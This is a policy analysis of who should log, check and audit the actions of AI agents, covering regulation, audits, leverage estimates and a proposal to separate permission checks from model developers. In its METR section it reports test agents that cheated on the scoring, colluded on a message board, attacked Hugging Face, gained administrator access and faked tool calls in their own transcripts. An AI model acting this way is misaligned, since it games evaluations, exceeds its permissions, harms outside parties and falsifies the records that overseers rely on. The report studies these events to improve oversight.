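The SAFE AI Act could still affect the action layer indirectly, because it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose a customer runs Anthropic's agent software on its own server and the agent deletes another firm's files. Anthropic might have to pay, even though the only complete log is on the customer's server. Developers would then have a reason to demand access to such logs, or to stop offering software that leaves them without logs.

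Most of the act's measures would also take 18 months to come into force, although the government would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If Congress passed the act in July 2027, the delayed measures would begin in January 2029, only a year before the forecast period ends.

### Voluntary commitments and standards

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). The federal task force behind the accord then told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

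The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors and form internal safety-monitoring teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so the agreement covers only one of the three largest cloud providers. The commitments will be more useful if the companies let auditors publish their findings and choose which records to examine.

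In February 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, started an initiative on technical standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation. In the paper, NIST asked how a company should identify an agent, grant and withdraw its permissions, and link its actions to a person in records that no one can later deny. It considered existing standards, including MCP and OAuth, instead of proposing a new system. NIST cannot make companies follow its advice, but regulators and large customers often write its standards into their own requirements. A common log format could help auditors more than another general duty to keep logs, because it would let them compare records from several operators.

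### What an auditor needs to check an agent

If a company's finance agent pays $40,000 to the wrong account, an auditor trying to find out why needs the agent's instructions, its tool calls and their results, and the bank's record of the payment. The auditor can't establish that one operator's log is complete from that log alone. If the gateway's log lists 980 payments that month and the bank's lists 1,000, then 20 payments went around the gateway, and the auditor knows to look for another route.

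The records must also lead to someone who is accountable for the payment. Blycha and colleagues point out that existing protocols can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible or whether that person had the authority to give permission. For example, the payment might have been made with the login of a junior employee who had left the company. This gap is real. To close it, they propose a public registry that ties each agent to a legal person, and they are promoting their own design for one.

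Chan and colleagues note that such a link can be kept private. A trusted intermediary could hold a person's identity and release it only when the law requires, much as a licence plate identifies a driver to the police but not to other drivers. More than one person may also be responsible, such as the employee who used the agent and the manager who reviewed its work.

Next, the auditor has to know what the agent was allowed to do when it made the payment. The rules may have changed since then, so the operator must keep every old version of the rules, the model, the harness and the agent's instructions, with the dates when each applied. Without these records, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent broke a rule or the company changed the rule afterwards.

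Finally, the operator should not control the audit. If the operator chooses the evidence, can edit the logs or can remove findings from the report, outsiders have to trust the operator as well as the auditor. The auditor can still work for a fee and be independent, as financial auditors do.

Many software suppliers already offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's controls. The report always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, accurate processing, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months to a year.

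A SOC 2 report on a gateway company could make the gateway's records more credible by showing that the company limits who can edit logs, reviews changes to its software and removes former employees' access. It does not show that the customer wrote sensible rules, that every agent used the gateway or that a particular payment was right. The company also describes the system that the accountants will examine, so it can leave out a new agent product.

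Auditors would also need larger samples to check agents' decisions. Accountants often test a control by looking at a few dozen cases, but if 1% of an agent's payments broke company policy, a random sample of 25 would have only a 22% chance of including a violation. An auditor could instead have software check every payment against the written rules and have people review only the doubtful ones.

### How METR reconstructed the July 2026 incident

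The attack on Hugging Face shows that investigators can learn a lot from good records but still depend on the company that holds them. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended and looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research to reconstruct the events in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

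The investigators relied on two sets of records, both held by OpenAI. One was a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. The other contained about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators could trace how a plan spread from one agent to hundreds by matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

They also tested how complete the transcripts were by searching for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but most transcripts had small gaps, so the recorded actions covered a bit over 90%. Agents had also passed some information through outside services, and OpenAI's records would not show all of it.

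The agents made the evidence less reliable. They wrongly believed the test's scorer would read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contain faked tool calls, in which the recorded command is not the one that ran. The fakes METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to computers running its software. METR thought it unlikely that they had altered the board much, but could not rule it out. An agent's log is therefore safer on a system the agent cannot reach.

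There was also too much material for people to read in full. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and even at one million each, a person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to read 1,300 of them. METR had AI agents do much of the reading, using GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5% of the agents under investigation. The AI readers made errors, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it.

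OpenAI gave the investigators unusually broad access. They spent six days at its offices, spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received more transcripts after pointing out gaps in the first set. But OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from the report and allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR reports that, apart from cases it marks, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI paid no fee but provided free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000. METR acknowledges that it weighed the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

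METR had no legal right to investigate. According to The Decoder, it has since called for independent investigators to get complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run the models involved and search their training data. A right to run the models would matter in a case like this one because about 95% of the agents used an internal model that the public cannot use. SB 53 would not guarantee any of this access. Its provision on models that deceive their developers might cover the faked tool calls, but only if they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Even then, it would require a report from the company, not an outside investigation.

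### Operators outside these powers

Independent brokers are the largest gap in oversight among companies that sell the action layer. No AI rule requires a broker to keep records of agents' actions or show them to anyone unless it works for banks or, from December 2027, supplies a high-risk system in the EU. A large enough broker might count as a cloud service under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law. It would then have to protect its systems and report major security incidents, but a harmful decision made by an agent with valid permission would not normally count as one. The Commission's proposed changes to NIS2 are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

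Regulation covers cloud providers better as suppliers to banks than as operators of agents. If a hospital chain and a bank both use AgentCore's gateway, DORA gives financial regulators a way to inspect the service the bank uses. Health regulators have no equivalent power to examine how the gateway controls the hospital's agents.

Companies that write their own harness are even harder for regulators and auditors to reach, especially if they run a downloaded model. The AI Act may impose duties on them for high-risk uses, but they can choose what logs to keep for ordinary office work or coding. Directories of tools and people who run agents on their own computers have no particular duties either.

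General law still applies to all of these operators. A court can order a broker to produce its logs, and data protection authorities can investigate if an agent exposes personal information. But these powers mostly work after someone has noticed harm, and they cannot recover a log that the operator never kept.

Some companies could not answer an auditor's questions even if they wanted to. Blycha and colleagues believe that employees in most organisations now use agents without approval, often without the directors' knowledge. They give no figures, but an employee can start using an agent in minutes. If an unapproved agent running a downloaded model on a laptop issued the shop's $180 refund, Stripe and the banks would have records of the payment, but quite possibly no one would have a record of why the agent made it.

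## Which outcome gives the most practical leverage

A regulator that can give orders must still decide who should receive them. An order to an operator achieves little if few agents use its systems, if the operator cannot tell which actions the order covers, or if users move their agents elsewhere in response.

### A measure of leverage

Suppose a regulator orders the largest operators to get a person's approval before an agent sends a customer's personal data outside a company. Multiplying four numbers gives a rough estimate of the order's leverage:

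leverage = coverage × interpretation × compliance × (1 − displacement)

Coverage is again the share of relevant actions that pass through the overseen operators, but here only actions that send something out of the company are relevant. Interpretation is the share of covered actions that the operators understand well enough to apply the order, for example by recognising that an attachment contains medical records. Compliance is the chance that they carry out the order. Displacement is the share of the covered activity that then moves to other routes.

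The numbers below are illustrative assumptions, not measurements:

| Who runs most of the action layer | Coverage | Interpretation | Compliance | Displacement | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | 70% | 80% | 70% | 25% | 29% |
| Cloud providers | 50% | 60% | 85% | 15% | 22% |
| Independent brokers | 40% | 65% | 50% | 30% | 9% |

For developers, the product is 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.294, so the order would work for about 29% of the relevant actions. Developers have the highest coverage because their harnesses run most personal agents and many coding agents, including those on users' own machines. They also see the conversation, so they can often tell where the text of an email came from. Cloud providers see less of the conversation, but they are used to regulators' demands, and their customers find it hard to leave. The brokers' coverage is low because the order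 reaches only the largest of many small companies.

Coverage is the input most likely to change the ranking. If a quarter of the developers' covered actions moved to software that customers run themselves, like Anthropic's November version, the developers' coverage would fall to 52.5% and their leverage to 22%, level with the cloud providers'. Displacement would have to rise from 25% to about 45% to have the same effect. No single change would put brokers first. Even if they were certain to obey, their leverage would only double, to 18%.

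The gap between developers and cloud providers is also smaller than the uncertainty. Developers' leverage would be 16% if every input were ten percentage points worse for them, and cloud providers' would be 38% if every input were ten points better for them. The brokers' last place is more secure, though it depends partly on no law covering them.

The product gives a leaked address the same weight as a leaked medical history. It also treats the four inputs as independent, although a stricter order would probably drive more users away, and those users may be the ones who cause the most harm. Nor does it reflect what the leverage is used for, since high leverage would help a government looking for dissidents as much as one protecting patients.

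### Six tasks for an overseer

A single number also hides the fact that each kind of operator is good at different tasks:

| Task | Developers | Cloud providers | Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing actions | Strong: conversation, calls and results | Medium: calls through the gateway, in detail only if the customer turns on tracing | Medium: calls from many models, often without the conversation |
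| Tracing actions to a person | Medium: know the account holder, but not always the employee | Strong: company identity systems | Medium: know whose login the agent used |
| Stopping actions quickly | Strong for agents they host | Strong: can cut off credentials, network and machines | Medium: can stop only the calls they carry |
| Changing behaviour across all users | Strong: can change the model or harness | Weak: can change only what agents may do | Weak, for the same reason |
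| Auditing independently | Weak: would be judging their own product | Medium: some own stakes in developers | Strong, but the audited company pays them |
| Reaching foreign or downloadable models | Weak: control only their own models | Medium: can shut down rented machines | Weak: the owner can go around them |

Developers have the strongest case when an action looks innocent from the outside. Suppose a support agent emails a spreadsheet to a supplier. A gateway records an ordinary email, but the developer can see that the agent had just opened a file of patients' names and misread its instructions. The developer can then train the next model to avoid the mistake, which would help every customer, including those who never noticed it.

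That reach makes the developer a single point of failure. Stein warns that an alignment failure in a widely used model would spread to every agent built on it, and that one bad update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems. A developer that also runs the permission check might not catch such a failure, especially if the check relies on a similar model, as Anthropic's "auto" setting may. An exact rule written by someone else, such as a $500 limit, would still hold.

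Cloud providers are strongest at linking an agent to a person. Chan and colleagues point out that many online services know their users only by pseudonym, and that one person can use many false identities to overwhelm a system such as an online vote. A company's agents on AWS or Azure, by contrast, act under identities that its administrators created, and the cloud provider knows who pays for them. Financial regulators already supervise the largest cloud providers, so they have contacts there and contracts to rely on.

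Brokers can see combinations of actions that no single developer sees. Suppose a company's Claude agent changes a supplier's bank details, and an hour later its OpenAI agent pays that supplier's invoice. Each developer's log contains one normal action. A broker that handles both calls has the whole sequence, and it has no reason to protect either model's reputation.

The openness that helps brokers also lets regulators learn some things without ordering anyone to help. Stein's collection includes an unofficial Google Calendar tool published in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own calendar connection and eight months before OpenAI did. Stein used the same method to track tools for financial transactions in a trial with the UK's financial authorities. A regulator can therefore use public listings to spot a new kind of action early, but not to find out who takes it.

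None of the three outcomes gives much leverage over foreign users. Stein traced about half of tool downloads to the United States, a fifth to Western Europe and 5% to China. The figures come from a library that Western programmers favour, so they probably understate use in China. Even on these figures, an American order that applied only to users in the United States would miss about half of the downloads. If the model also runs on its owner's machine abroad, usually only the destination service can refuse the action.

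### Whether fewer operators means more leverage

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues in detail for regulating AI through a few large companies. It proposes that firms renting out large amounts of computing power should protect AI models from theft, keep records, verify what customers report, and cut off customers that break the rules. One provider usually serves several AI companies, and it can use its billing data to identify the few customers big enough to matter. Banks already do something similar when they check customers' identities, and there are far fewer cloud providers than banks.

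A regulator can inspect the same share of agents' actions faster when fewer operators handle them. Suppose it can inspect ten operators a year. If six operators each handle 10% of agents' actions, the regulator can cover 60% of the actions every year. If 300 operators each handle 0.2%, the total is still 60%, but inspecting them all takes 30 years.

But the argument applies less well to tool calls. Heim and colleagues wrote about the most advanced models, and their definition of a computing provider excludes services that offer ready-made models. They conclude that providers can probably tell from technical data whether a customer is training a large model, and how much computing it uses. Providers cannot check whether a customer ran a particular safety test unless they have access to its code and data. Billing data also would not show that an agent had emailed the wrong supplier, so a cloud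 provider would need to run the gateway as well to detect that.

An older theory helps explain when an intermediary makes a good enforcer. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should penalise people who did not commit a wrong but could have prevented it by refusing to help, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions and applies them to the internet. Agents meet them only in part:

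| Kraakman's condition | How far it holds for agents |
|---|---|
| Practicable penalties cannot deter serious misconduct | Holds for anonymous users and those who cannot pay; holds less for a bank or a large shop |
| Private incentives to prevent it are too weak | Holds where the harm falls on outsiders; companies already pay to protect themselves |
| The gatekeeper can and will stop it, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Holds for hosted agents; fails where the user can switch to a downloaded model |
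| The law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at reasonable cost | Holds for clear rules, such as spending limits; doubtful for judgements about intent |

Having fewer operators makes inspection easier, which helps with detection. It also leaves a wrongdoer with fewer options, but only if the ways of running agents without those operators are poor. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed software for sharing music and other files. According to Zittrain, the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because the newest versions no longer needed a central company that a court could shut down. A harsh rule for hosted agents could similarly make downloadable models more attractive.

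Liability can also discourage operators from monitoring their systems. In 1991 the online service CompuServe escaped liability for a subscriber's allegedly defamatory newsletter because the court believed it did not screen such material. In 1995 a court held its competitor Prodigy to a stricter standard because Prodigy did screen its message boards. Until Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling a year later, a company reading the two cases would have concluded that it was safer not to screen content.

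*Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews research on the same problem inside companies. A firm that monitors its employees can prevent some misconduct, but it also creates evidence against itself. If the second effect is larger, the firm may monitor less or withhold what it finds. A developer that has to pay for its model's mistakes would face this problem if it also kept the only log. One remedy in the research is to penalise a firm for failing to monitor properly and separately make it pay something for any harm that occurs.

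Capture, where a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, is also more dangerous when there are few companies. The regulator needs their cooperation and often hires from the same small group of experts. If one of the six large operators in the example falsified its records, it would hide 10% of all actions from the regulator, compared with 0.2% for a small operator. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud provider and a developer with close financial ties have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest protecting whistleblowers, requiring more outside scrutiny and possibly licensing the providers.

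A broker or auditor that reports its customers' violations may lose those customers to one that reports fewer. Shapira (2024) argues in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that outside compliance advisers should themselves be more accountable. Courts often block a company's claims against advisers who failed to stop the company's own wrongdoing. Shapira suggests relaxing that rule and letting shareholders inspect the advisers' work.

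### Surveillance and pressure from governments

A complete log of a personal agent could reveal its user's illnesses, debts, friends and political views. Laidlaw's *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (2010) criticises earlier theories for treating the people subject to gatekeeping only as possible wrongdoers. Those people also have rights to privacy and free expression, and a private gatekeeper does not have the duties of a public authority. *The New Gatekeepers* similarly finds that using companies as enforcers can help regulators with few resources, but that a badly designed system gives those companies "unaccountable authority".

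Concentration makes such records easier for governments to collect. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government used surveillance law in 2022 to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts. A 2017 Chinese law requires companies to assist state intelligence work. Spreading logs across many brokers would protect people better against governments than against thieves, because it would slow mass collection but leave more copies with companies that have small security teams.

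Governments can also pressure an operator over the limits it sets. The US Defense Department began using Anthropic's Claude in military operations in 2024. In early 2026 Anthropic declined to remove restrictions on using the model for lethal autonomous warfare and for surveillance of Americans, according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that buying from Anthropic posed a supply-chain risk to national security, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reports.

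Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with opposite results. In August Judge Rita Lin found that the government wanted to make "a public example" of the company for criticising it, and her ruling is still in effect. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the company's March designation as a supply chain risk, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat a supplier's open enforcement of its restrictions as a supply chain risk.

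The same appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

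Both sides have serious arguments. AFPI, a think tank that filed a brief supporting the government, argues that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology is an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage, and that accountable officials should decide how to fight a war. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If a few developers ran most of the systems through which AI agents act, a government could try to change the limits on millions of agents by threatening those developers' contracts. The developers could also refuse a lawful request from an elected government, which would have few other suppliers.

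Moving permission checks to another company would not have settled this dispute, because Anthropic's limits were in its contract and in the model itself. A choice of several capable models would have helped more. But separate checks would make it harder for any government to loosen the rules on everyone's agents by pressuring one developer.

### How web certificates work with many issuers

On the web, many companies vouch for the identity of websites, and a few browser makers enforce the rules. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs proof that it has reached the bank. Certificate authorities supply that proof by signing a certificate that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. Dozens of authorities can do this, and most can vouch for almost any site, so one careless authority can endanger users across the web. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority,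 and issued more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to spy on the Google traffic of about 300,000 people, mostly in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Engineers at Google then designed Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, whose operators cannot remove an entry without detection. Each log returns a signed receipt. Since 2018 Chrome has rejected new certificates that lack receipts, and Apple adopted a similar rule that year. A bank can search the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

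The logs made it possible to discipline even Symantec, one of the biggest certificate authorities. In 2015 Google used them to discover that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. After investigators uncovered more failures, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's certificates in stages, finishing in 2018. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor.

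Certificates therefore show that oversight can work with many operators. But the system still depends on a handful of browser makers, who decide which certificate authorities to trust. Google also runs its own authority, so it judges its competitors. The browser makers' power is at least narrow, and they have used it against a government. When Kazakhstan told its citizens in 2019 to install a certificate that would let the state read their web traffic, Google, Apple and Mozilla blocked the certificate.

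Agents' logs cannot be public in the same way, because they contain private messages and business secrets. An operator could instead publish an hourly fingerprint of its log, a short string calculated from the file that would change if even one character did. An auditor who later received the log could recalculate the fingerprint to see whether anyone had altered the log since publication. The auditor would still have to check the log against the bank's or the shop's records to find any actions missing from it.

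Someone would also have to fill the browser makers' role by refusing actions without a receipt. Stripe, for example, could reject an agent's refund above $1,000 unless the request included a receipt from an approved log. Without such refusals, a receipt rule could go unenforced, as email's DMARC records often do.

### Separating the check and the log from the model's maker

A regulator could combine the strengths of the three outcomes by leaving the model and the loop with the developer but requiring a different company to run the permission check and keep the log. The rule would exempt ordinary coding and cover only consequential actions, such as payments above a set amount, the release of personal data and the deletion of another company's records.

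Each record would use a common format and contain what an auditor needs to check the action, including the rule that applied and the decision. The harness would also send an encrypted copy of the conversation, which the log's keeper could not read. An auditor could open the copy after an incident, but a government would need a court order. This follows Heim and colleagues' advice that providers should often keep information themselves and release it only when the law already requires it.

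Separation gives no more leverage than the developers' outcome. Suppose coverage stays at 70% and interpretation falls to 75% because the outside check has access to less of the conversation. Suppose also that compliance rises to 80% because either company can carry out an order, and displacement rises to 30% because the extra step annoys some users. Leverage is again 0.294, or 29%. The exact tie is a coincidence, but there is little reason to expect a large gain.

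The main advantage of separation is better evidence, because the developer would no longer hold the only record of its product's behaviour in a dispute over a failed agent. An outside company would also see sequences of actions that involve several models. Separation would help in most of the forecast futures, including one in which developers control most agents. It is therefore probably better for consequential actions than leaving everything to developers, cloud providers or brokers alone. It would not affect a downloaded model running on its owner's machine, except where a service requires a receipt.

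The case would be weaker if developers responded by monitoring their agents less. Only developers can read the whole conversation as it happens, so the rule should require the outside check in addition to their own monitoring. It would also need to penalise a poor check or a missing record, not just the harm that follows. Otherwise the new gatekeeper would have the same reason to avoid checking as CompuServe's competitors did.

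Choosing who may run the check is difficult. A strict independence rule would exclude the three largest cloud providers, because they have their own models and stakes in other developers, and would leave the work mainly to small brokers. A practical compromise would be to let a cloud provider run the check if an outside auditor tested the service every year and the developer could not edit the records.

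The cost depends mostly on audits and staff. Suppose a company's agents take 200,000 consequential actions a year, a gateway costs $10,000, and a yearly audit costs $40,000. If the check sends 1% of the actions to a person who spends three minutes on each at $60 an hour, that adds $6,000, for a total of $56,000, or 28 cents per action. A company with a tenth as many actions would pay about $2.53 for each, because most of the cost is fixed. If 200 customers of one gateway shared a single $200,000 audit, the smaller company's cost would fall to 58 cents per action. Shared audits would make the rule affordable, but they would also favour large gateways.

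Separation would also make agents slightly slower and less reliable. Few users would notice the delay, but outages would matter more. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year, and an agent that needs two such services would stop for about 17.5 hours if their failures never overlapped. A company could let agents continue without the check during an outage, but an attacker would then have a reason to cause one. Waiting is usually better for payments and deletions.

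Privacy is also at risk, because a second company would hold details of what people's agents do. Encrypting the conversation reduces the risk, but the calls can still reveal a great deal, such as a payment to a clinic.

Separation is worth its drawbacks only where simpler rules fail. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that making gatekeepers liable is justified only if doing so, alongside direct penalties, deters wrongdoing more cheaply than the alternatives would. If a large shop's agent issues wrong refunds, the shop loses its own money, so it already has a strong reason to fix the problem. The case for separation is strongest for agents that can harm people who have no contract with the company using the agent, particularly if the company could not afford to compensate them.
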